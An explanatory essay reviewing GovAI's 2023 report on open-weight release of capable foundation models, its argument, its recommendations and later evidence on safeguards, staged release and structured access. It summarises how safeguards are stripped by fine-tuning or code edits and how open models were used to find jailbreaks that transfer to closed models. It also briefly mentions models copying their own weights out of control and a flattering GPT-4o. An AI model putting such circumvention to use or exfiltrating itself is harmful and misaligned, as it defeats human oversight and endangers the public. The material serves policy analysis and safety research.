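# GovAI's 2023 Report "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models"

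## What the report claims and what it means by "open source"

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, is a policy report on whether AI developers should let anyone download their most powerful models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, published it at the end of September 2023. Its 22 authors conclude that some models likely to arrive soon may be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first, and that developers can get much of the benefit of open release in safer ways. Foundation models, such as GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT at the time, are AI models trained broadly enough that people can adapt them to many different tasks.

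AI companies had split over the question that summer. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) released Llama 2, a family of language models, for anyone to download and use, including commercially. Meta argued that openness was also safer, because many developers could test the models and fix problems quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their best models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, only through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Politicians had to take a side too, because some parties wanted the European Union's AI Act to exempt open-source developers. Seger, who led the work, told Daniel Filan (2023), the host of a podcast on AI risk, that the debate was polarising quickly and that she wanted to cut through it.

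Her co-authors came from GovAI, several universities and think tanks such as the Brookings Institution. A notice on the first page says that, because there are so many authors, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Seger told Filan that this applied to her as well.

### What a downloader gets

The makers of a conventional program either publish its source code or keep it private. An AI model has more parts, and its developer can share any of them and withhold the rest. The architecture is the code that specifies the model's layers and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training. Training code produces the weights, and inference code runs the finished model. Experts disagree about how many of these parts must be public before a model counts as open. Seger and colleagues call a model open-source if anyone can download its architecture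 and trained weights at no cost. Most people now call such a model "open-weight".

Those two pieces are enough to run the model. A competent programmer can write the missing inference code, or ask a chatbot to, and it need not match the original. According to the report, the largest Llama 2 model takes up about 129 gigabytes and fits on two specialised chips, which together rent for about $4 an hour. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training, which took Meta about 1.72 million chip-hours, or $1.7 million to $3.4 million at $1 to $2 per chip-hour.

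Anyone who downloads the model can also change it. They can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further to alter what it does, at far lower cost than the original training. A small company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. Someone with worse intentions can use fine-tuning against the model's safeguards, which are the filters and training meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Some safeguards can be removed without any training. Deleting a single line of inference code turned off the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

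Code without weights is much less useful to most people, because they would have to train the model themselves. In 2023, "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in coming years. Only large technology companies, states and a few rich start-ups can afford that. The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls over time. Training GPT-3, the strongest such model of mid-2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more; by September 2022 a developer could in theory match it for $450,000. Weights also leak, as happened with the first LLaMA model in early 2023. Meta released the code publicly but gave the weights only to researchers it approved, and within about a week the weights were circulating online.

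Several arrangements fall between a fully private model and a free download, and none of them is open-source as the report defines it. Structured access lets people use or study a model through a channel the developer controls, usually an API, without receiving the weights. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to named, vetted recipients. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps and watches how people use it before taking the next one. The last step may be open release.

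### The dispute over Llama 2's licence

Since 1998, software developers have used "open source" in a stricter sense, to describe a licence that meets ten criteria maintained by the Open Source Initiative. Llama 2's licence did not meet them. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to request a separate licence, which Meta was free to refuse. Nobody could use the model or its output to improve a rival language model. Meta also attached a long list of prohibited uses, from weapons development to the operation of critical infrastructure.

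In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It said the licence failed two of the ten criteria for open source, which forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of use. The Initiative defended the second criterion by arguing that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. Freedom of use let the Linux kernel spread into medical devices and rockets, it said, while Meta's terms ruled out work with controlled substances, some of which might do a lot of good. EleutherAI, a group that releases its own open models, agreed that Llama 2 was not open source, though The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* also quoted its praise for the licence as Meta's most permissive yet. The Open Source Initiative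 repeated its complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the main restriction, the 700-million-user clause.

Seger and colleagues accept that Llama 2 was not open source in the traditional sense, but they set licences aside because their concern is what people can physically do with a model. A licence condition will not stop someone planning a chemical attack, and a developer can hardly trace breaches once other people have copies on their own machines.

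That seems right for deliberate misuse. It is less convincing for the other danger the report discusses, which is that a flaw in one foundation model spreads into the many products built on it. Most people building those products obey the law and read licences. In a 2024 interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger conceded that an open licence is very much what enables this kind of spread. So a restrictive licence might reduce the spread of flaws while doing almost nothing about deliberate misuse.

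### Why "highly capable" and not "frontier"

Seger and colleagues use "highly capable foundation model" to mean one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. Most policy writers at the time used the term "frontier" models, meaning those at the leading edge of development, and Seger told Filan that these were basically the models she had in mind. She and her colleagues avoided the term because the frontier moves. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it can still do so two years later, when better models have overtaken it and a rule written for frontier models no longer applies to it.

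The definition describes a model's breadth and skill, but the report is concerned with harm, which doesn't always depend on them. The report cites work by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who showed that people could use narrow drug-discovery tools to design chemical weapons. It puts such models outside its scope but urges similar care with them. It also gives no score or test for deciding whether a particular model meets the definition. When Filan remarked that the term was a little unclear, Seger agreed and said it helped to start from the risks.

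The report focuses on extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. It cites an earlier paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, which gives as examples tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dangerous abilities the report lists include helping non-experts obtain biological weapons, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power and producing highly persuasive disinformation at scale. It also mentions, as a more speculative risk, models that copy their own weights out of the developer's control. The report notes that existing models already cause harm through bias, fraud and abusive imagery, but it does not base its case for withholding a model on these harms.

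### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs like this:

1. Some highly capable foundation models likely to be developed in the near future may carry extreme risks.
2. Releasing such models openly could, on balance, make those risks worse.
3. Developers and governments can pursue many of the goals of open release by less risky means.
4. Therefore some highly capable models should not be open-sourced, at least initially.

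Seger and colleagues support their first premise with early signs and a trend. Their most specific evidence comes from Anthropic, which had biosecurity experts test its model Claude and reported in July 2023 that language models without safeguards could speed up a malicious actor's biological work compared with internet access alone. Anthropic judged the effect "likely small today" but expected it to become serious within two or three years. That comparison concerns what later writers call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or other models, already allow. The evidence is a forecast from a single company, which sold access to its own models and did not release their weights. Seger and colleagues do not rely on it heavily. They call it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and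 in a footnote they decline to predict how risky that generation will be. The premise is therefore a reason for precaution, and it requires only that extreme risks be a real possibility.

The second premise concerns the offence-defence balance, or whether a publication helps those who would misuse a technology more than those who guard against misuse. With ordinary software, openness often favours defenders, who find and patch holes quickly. The report tentatively concludes that highly capable AI will probably favour attackers, because they can strip out a released model's safeguards, while its flaws are slow and costly to fix and the fixes are hard to spread. It adds that the balance will probably vary from model to model.

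The third premise matters more than it may seem to, because the first two establish only that open release has a downside. A dangerous model might still be worth opening if the benefits were large enough and available in no other way. The report therefore devotes much of its length to three groups of benefits: outside evaluation of models, faster progress and wider control over AI. For each, it considers how far other measures could provide the same benefit, and it acknowledges that these substitutes have shortcomings of their own.

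The argument also rests on an assumption missing from the list, that some models are too dangerous to open-source but acceptable for a company to hold. Filan asked Seger whether a model too dangerous to open-source would also be too dangerous to build. She acknowledged the force of the question, but answered that a coordinated halt to AI development was unlikely, that more capable systems might also bring great benefits, and that it is easier to keep people safe when the most dangerous systems are not widely available. The argument will not persuade readers who think every model is either harmless or too dangerous even for a company to hold.

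### The five recommendations and their limits

Seger and colleagues address five recommendations to developers, governments and the bodies that set technical standards:

1. Developers and governments should accept that opening certain highly capable models will be too dangerous, at any rate to begin with.
2. Developers should carry out rigorous risk assessments before they decide. These must cover what a model could do after someone has fine-tuned it or removed its safeguards, so outside testers need fine-tuning access before release.
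3. Developers should work out why they want to open a model and consider alternatives that serve the same ends at lower risk.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should together write fine-grained standards for which components of a model to release and when.
5. Governments should oversee open-source models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

The fifth recommendation involves the strongest enforcement. The report considers companies unlikely to assess their own models thoroughly or act on bad results unless compelled, and it expects some to pick friendly auditors. It discusses holding developers liable for foreseeable harm, and regulation backed by fines or by a licensing regime, under which a developer would need the state's permission before deploying a model. Liability is less restrictive, but courts can apply it only after deployment,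 when the decision can't be reversed. Regulation can apply beforehand, but it raises compliance costs and the regulated companies may come to steer the regulator. The report also warns that for-profit companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. It doesn't say which mix of measures a government should adopt.

The report qualifies the rest of its case too, saying that open release had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development up to that point. It does not claim that any existing model was already too risky, and Seger told Filan that in her opinion no system capable of such harm yet existed. She also described the paper to him as "very pro-open source in the vast majority of cases". The phrase "at least initially" is another serious qualification, because a model that a developer withholds now may become safe to open later, once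 society is more resilient and defenders have better tools. The report offers no test for when that has happened.

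## Why release cannot be undone, and whom it helps

Seger and colleagues write that open release has no "undo" function. If a model turns out to be dangerous after its developer has published the weights, the developer can't reverse the release. Publishing the weights means losing several kinds of control, some more completely than others.

### What a developer can no longer do

The most obvious loss from publishing a model's weights is the ability to recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Seger co-wrote, compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b,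 which people came to download more than 3 million times a month, and it has no way to roll back those copies.

A developer keeps some influence after release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a developer can ask hosting sites to stop downloads. It may also be able to arrange some monitoring with companies that run open models for customers. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on.

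The developer also loses control over what the model will do. Removing a safeguard is usually cheap. Adding a dangerous ability is harder, because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and some skill. The owner of an API can inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, whereas nobody inspects what happens on a private machine. (The contrast is not perfect, since customers have sometimes fine-tuned away the safeguards of closed models too.)

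A shortage of skilled attackers offers limited protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

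Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models to automate the search for prompts that defeat safeguards. The prompts also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, whose weights were private.

Finally, a developer can't make anyone install a fix for a released model. Ordinary software has this problem too, because people skip updates, don't know they are running an old version, or find that the new one breaks something else. But a software patch usually protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model often removes an ability that person may want. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator has a reason to refuse an update that blocks nudity, and a criminal has a stronger reason to refuse one that stops the model from helping with crimes.

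Developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights, but the other two problems are matters of degree. Better engineering might make safeguards harder to remove. Users' ability to refuse updates matters most when they want the function an update removes, and a law-abiding company will often install the fix.

### What irreversibility adds

The fact that a decision is irreversible changes when a developer should make it, but doesn't make it wrong. The following small example, which does not come from the GovAI report, illustrates this.

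Suppose that opening a model yields a benefit of 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that it will also cause a harm of 150 in the second year. One year of use, open or restricted, shows whether opening the model leads to the harm. Restricted use yields none of the benefit.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Open now, if withdrawal is possible | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 |
| Open now, if withdrawal is impossible | 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 |
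| Restrict for a year, then open if no harm is coming | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

If the developer could withdraw the model, it should open it at once, gain the first year's benefit, and withdraw it in the one case in ten where harm is coming. Otherwise, it should wait. Opening at once is still worth more than never opening, which is worth 0, so a developer that asked only whether the benefits exceed the expected harm would open at once and lose the extra 4 it would gain by waiting.

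The result depends on the size of the harm. With a harm of 110, opening permanently and waiting are both worth 9. With any smaller harm, opening now is again the better choice, even though nobody can reverse it. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for delay only when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit, which fits the report's focus on extreme risks.

The example also assumes that the developer would learn as much from a year of restricted use as from a year of open use, and it may not. Seger and colleagues say that a large pool of contributors is valuable for finding unknown problems. Some abilities are discovered many months after release, and some appear only once outsiders have modified the weights. Suppose restricted use would reveal a coming harm with probability *q*. If it doesn't, the developer opens the model in year two and loses 140 (the harm of 150, less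 that year's benefit). Waiting is therefore worth 9 − 14 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 5 only if *q* is above about 71%. A developer that expects to learn little from restricted use, even from a careful staged release, has a much weaker reason to wait.

Lessons from open use come too late for the developer to withdraw that model, but they can still help people prepare defences or make better decisions about the next one.

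Real figures for the harm are hard to find. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, offers one estimate. Its author guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that open models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. The author still thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI systems under human control, and an AI takeover is, in the author's view, a much larger danger. But the author would not campaign for such releases, and expects them to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research. A person can therefore accept that release is irreversible, expect many deaths, and still reject the report's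 conclusion because they think the research would prevent greater harm.

### Attackers and defenders

Irreversibility would worry people less if open release helped defenders more than attackers. To assess whether it does, the report uses a framework from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). In 2019, OpenAI had withheld the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator. Critics objected by pointing to computer security, where researchers normally publish a weakness once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe then asked whether that practice suits AI. Seger and colleagues condense their framework into five factors, which differ between a software bug and a flaw or dangerous ability in a model.

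| Factor | Software bug | Model flaw or dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: would people have obtained it anyway? | Often yes, because attackers find bugs themselves | Often no, because few can afford to train a leading model |
| Absorption and application: can they use it? | Depends on the bug; ready-made attack code needs little skill | Running a model needs modest skill, altering it rather more |
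| Resources for solutions: how many more people will work on defences? | Many programmers can read the code | Many researchers can study the model, but the work is slow and costly |
| Availability of solutions: does a good fix exist? | Usually, often within weeks | Often only a partial one |
| Cost of spreading solutions | Low, thanks to automatic updates | High, because each holder of a copy decides |

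The cost figures for Llama 2 are relevant to the first row. Training the largest version cost $1.7 million by the lower estimate, enough to run it continuously for about 49 years at $4 an hour. A 750-word prompt costs between 0.2 and 6 cents. Serving millions of users is expensive, but an attacker may need only a few good answers, such as one that identifies a serious weakness in a power grid's software.

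Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of knowledge but can't produce it themselves. A state with its own AI laboratory gains little from someone else's weights, and so does a person who can't run them. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning today's largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the zone may be narrower for those models. They expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

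Defenders, too, can obtain knowledge without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe note that defenders are sometimes large technology companies whose many AI researchers would probably have made the discovery anyway. In those cases, publication gives them little new knowledge.

The last two rows show the biggest contrast with software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone to steal money. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no update can remove. Even a known fix may spread slowly. When a researcher published a flaw in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Downloaded models are more like those locks than like a website, which its owner can repair for everyone at once. Developers also often can't tell what in a model causes a bad behaviour, and a language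 model's outputs vary so much that it may be impossible to eliminate every harmful one.

The factor that most favours openness is the number of extra people who can work on defences. The case for openness may be stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Shevlane and Dafoe consider digital systems the easiest to repair on a large scale, and a model that finds vulnerabilities for attackers can also find them for the people who write patches. Tse and colleagues list this among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt such models and run them on their own machines. A new virus allows no such quick repair, and HIV, for example, still has no vaccine.

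Seger and colleagues are right to call their conclusion tentative. The balance depends on how the model is used and which components are released, and better defences could shift it. The framework also gives no way to weigh one factor against another. They are more confident that open release favours attackers more with AI than with ordinary software. That could be true even if open release helped defenders more than attackers with most models. Shevlane and Dafoe are similarly careful, and expect publication to be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases". They also leave economic and scientific benefits out of the calculation.

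### Can safeguards survive release?

This argument would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that users couldn't remove. No reliable method existed in 2023, and Seger and colleagues wrote that it was often better for a model not to have the worrying ability at all. They gave the example of Stability AI, which removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion because users could so easily switch off the first version's filter.

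Before releasing the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving the answers its trainers want. When they rewarded compliance with harmful requests, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with specialist data and web browsing, and another for hacking, on 264 practice challenges.

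The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused requests and could search the web. On OpenAI's tests it trailed o3, one of the company's closed models, on all but one measure, where it led by one point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved, and without hints neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on networks.

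OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company released the model after its safety advisory group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The experiment confirms that attackers can remove safeguards easily, and suggests that adding dangerous abilities is much harder, even with a leading company's tools. This is only partly reassuring, because if a stronger model already has the ability, an attacker only has to stop it from refusing. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology in July 2025. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which would put open models at a similar level by about the middle of 2026.

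The test may also have understated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a serious danger.

Filtering the training data is one way to follow the report's advice to leave a dangerous ability out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters used a list of keywords and discarded about 8% of documents. The more selective filter added a small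 AI classifier to keep harmless text in the last phase of training, and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The filtered models performed far worse on the removed subjects and as well as the others elsewhere. The team then tried to train them on the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The main rival method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not undo the effects of filtering.

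This is the best evidence so far for a safeguard that still works after release, but it has clear limits. The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say a determined attacker could easily train for longer. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the fairly harmless stand-in dataset they used, together with its accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also failed when someone supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped against that, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The models were small, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge, so answering them is very different from making a weapon.

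Filtering doesn't always work, either. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter. They read the evidence as showing that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for niche topics or for tendencies such as producing toxic text. It is unclear how much filtering helps against hacking, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

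No method available in late 2026 keeps safeguards in place against a determined and well-equipped user. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so designers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences, but incomplete. Methods for making a finished model forget knowledge tend to hide it rather than erase it, and slight retraining can bring it back. Encryption that would let only authorised people run or alter a model remains unproven on leading models. Defences have also been hard to compare, because researchers used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026), the first common benchmark for comparing them, covers 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering.

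"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" therefore recommends that developers judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced user could make of it, and that they set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model.

Even a partial safeguard can change the decision. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that filtering out virology data, or removing that knowledge from a trained model, might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. In the two-year example, halving the chance of harm to 5% raises the value of opening at once from 5 to 12.5, which is higher than the 9.5 for waiting.

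## Staged release, structured access and the other alternatives

Whether safer measures can replace open release depends on how much each benefit of open release matters for AI and how well the substitutes work. Seger and colleagues think the benefits of open-source software, namely outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control, each apply only partly to AI.

### Outside evaluation

Public scrutiny of an AI model helps more with complex safety problems, such as abilities that its makers did not intend or notice, than with simple bugs, such as a login error or a leak of user data. A company can fix simple bugs cheaply and can pay outsiders to report them.

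The first alternative to open-sourcing is staged release. In the version Seger and colleagues describe, the developer releases progressively larger models through an API, adding any necessary safeguards before each larger one. This also helps the developer decide whether to release the weights openly. If it had to add many safeguards between stages, open release would invite misuse, because anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards.

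If a developer has had to add many safeguards to a hosted model, that is a good reason to keep the weights private, but having added only a few is weaker evidence that the weights are safe to publish. People may behave differently when the developer can read their requests, and they can't freely alter a hosted model. Staged release also delays useful applications, and a cautious developer may lose customers to a faster one unless regulation slows them both.

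OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known example of staged release. The company published a version with 124 million weights in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, according to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues' *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The full model had about 1.5 billion, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates its release to 5 November.

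Seger and colleagues cite GPT-2 as a source for their idea of staged release, but OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage. It therefore could not withdraw a released model, add safeguards to it or see what people typed. It could only withhold the next larger model. To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums, where it found some discussion of misuse but no sign that the people involved had the skills or plans to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring could easily miss states and sophisticated criminal groups.

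OpenAI learned from the nine months it spent releasing GPT-2 in stages. Four research institutions studied the model under negotiated agreements. One team fine-tuned it to write propaganda for several ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Another asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, and OpenAI took the small increase between the two largest models as a reason to publish. In August OpenAI had written that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work, but when it released the full model, its own detector caught about 95% of that model's text.

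OpenAI's delay was useful only as long as others who could build a model like GPT-2 also held theirs back. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. One group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich planned to publish one too, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

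A hosted first stage can also fail. Irene Solaiman notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stability AI at first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Developers can also invite outsiders to test a model before release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI launched it, largely by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. Red teams need only send prompts and read the answers, but testers who want to find out what a model could do after fine-tuning need either the weights or an API that lets them fine-tune with few restrictions.

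Safety bounties involve more people, because the developer pays any member of the public who reports a new kind of failure. OpenAI's trial for ChatGPT drew over 1,500 submissions for prizes worth $20,000 in total. The submissions revealed few problems that the company's own red teams had missed, though OpenAI learned which attacks were most common. The trial is poor evidence of what a well-funded bounty could find, because the prizes came to about $13 per submission and OpenAI did little to publicise it. Some bounty hunters in ordinary computer security have earned more than $1 million. But bounty hunters who work through an API mostly test safeguards that would not remain effective after open release.

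### Faster progress

Seger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of progress and think open release most helps one of them, the development of new applications. Anyone can adapt an open model to a new purpose and test it inside a product without asking permission. Developers of closed models can instead allow plugins, which connect a hosted model to other services, and have each one reviewed before publication, but new ideas then have to wait for approval. One of the report's examples of a successful application is a language tutor that Duolingo built with ChatGPT, a closed model, so an API is enough for some of this work. An API is less useful to a firm that needs to know how the model was made or to change it in ways the API doesn't allow.

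How much API access limits safety research depends on the kind of research. Researchers who measure a model's abilities often need only prompts and answers. Those who try to change its behaviour need to fine-tune it, and they often can't learn enough about the model through an ordinary API. One team had to leave GPT-3 out of a comparison with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because it couldn't tell whether the two had started from the same base model. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need nearly full access.

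In 2023, Seger and colleagues argued that lack of access to models was not yet holding back interpretability research, because its methods could not handle the largest models and many academics lacked the computers to run them. Both reasons weaken as methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

The report proposes a research API as a substitute, which would give vetted researchers more freedom to fine-tune the model and examine its workings while the weights stayed on the developer's computers. Nobody had fully built one when the report came out.

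Open release contributes least to progress at the frontier of AI capability, since few outsiders have the money, data and staff to train a leading model. Their ideas still feed into the leading companies' work, and open models help to train future researchers. People disagree about whether faster progress at the frontier is desirable, and Seger and colleagues count it as a benefit only if the good it does outweighs the added risk. They suggest that developers collaborate with trusted partners, and that funders offer prizes of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in safety.

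Several of these proposals rely on gated download, the alternative closest to open release. Models released this way can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. Meta had said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would approve researchers case by case to "prevent misuse". Someone then posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks and that someone had asked for a link to be added to Meta's own code page.

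In June 2023, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive in a letter that Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They called Meta's protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered providing access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers.

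Better vetting would help, but a gated download is more likely to turn into an open release as more people receive the weights, because any recipient could leak them. If, for illustration, each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 10 recipients and about 63% with 100.

Seger and colleagues recommend that developers give weights only to researchers whose work requires them, check those researchers' backgrounds and intended uses, and put a unique fingerprint in each copy. A fingerprint might deter a leak or identify who was responsible, but it can't undo one. For a model that poses extreme risks, a research API seems much better wherever it can support the work.

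### Wider control

AI companies often say they are "democratising" AI. Seger told Filan that she had been frustrated by people who treated a model as democratised simply because its developer had open-sourced it. She and several colleagues had found that people used the word in four ways, and the GovAI report considers how much open release contributes to each kind of democratisation.

| What people want to spread | What open release contributes | What else the report suggests |
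|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | People can tailor models to their needs, though most also need a simple interface | Controlled use on the public's behalf |
| Development | Its largest and most direct contribution, but few can afford to build a leading model | Training, technical support and access to computing |
| Profits | Users keep more of the value, and developers face more competition | Taxes, pledges to share enormous profits, and payment for people whose work trained the models |
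| Governance, or decisions about AI | Very little for the general public | Citizens' assemblies, oversight boards and regulation |

Controlled use might suit a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. Only a few authorised people would run it, but everyone who needed the resulting medicines could have them.

Open release can also strengthen the company that releases the model. Outside programmers improve the model for free, and the company can build their improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Open-source developers also do not represent the public, since they tend to be similar in wealth, gender and location.

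Seger and colleagues suggest that citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to reflect the population, could help decide which models a company releases. Companies could also set up oversight boards with democratically chosen members. A more radical option is a "golden share", which can outvote all a company's other shares. A trust would hold it, under a committee that represents the public. Meta and OpenAI had already tried milder approaches. Meta had run public deliberations on difficult policy questions, and OpenAI had offered grants for experiments in democratic decision-making.

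Of all the substitutes for open-sourcing, assemblies and similar measures seem furthest from what they are meant to replace. They give people a say in a company's decisions, whereas open weights let people act without the company's agreement. An assembly is little help to a start-up or a researcher whose project the developer dislikes, and a company that convenes one voluntarily can ignore its conclusions.

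Seger would probably reply that wider access is not always what the public wants. She told Filan that a democratic process might decide some models are too dangerous to open, so more democratic governance could mean less open development. Filan suggested that the two could also support each other, because ChatGPT had shown many people what AI could do and so helped them decide what rules they wanted. Seger agreed.

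### Who decides on access

The main objection to structured access is that the developer usually decides who gets it and what they may study. It can pick a friendly auditor, favour researchers whose work serves its commercial interests, or refuse access that would expose a flaw. Seger and colleagues concede much of this and warn of "independence by permissions", where academics do sound and independent work but the developer's permissions determine which questions they can ask. Researchers may not know which permissions to request, because the developer has little incentive to reveal what it suspects about its model.

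The report proposes that an independent body decide who gets research access, and that governments consider making audits compulsory for large and potentially dangerous models. Auditors would publish their reports or send them to a government overseer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report. Such bodies could answer much of the objection, but they require either a law or a developer willing to give up some control.

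Outsiders' access was still limited in early 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access (they can query a model but can't examine or change its inner workings). Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In about a week, testers can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

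Access had improved somewhat, as testers in some recent evaluations had seen the models' written reasoning and had more time. Charnock and colleagues propose that for the biggest jumps in capability, evaluators should be able to inspect a model's internal workings, fine-tune it and see detailed information about its training data. Much of this is possible through an API. Such access carries risks, since a tester could work out parts of the model's design or misuse a version without safeguards, but they think security practices from other industries could probably manage those risks.

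### Restricted releases in 2026

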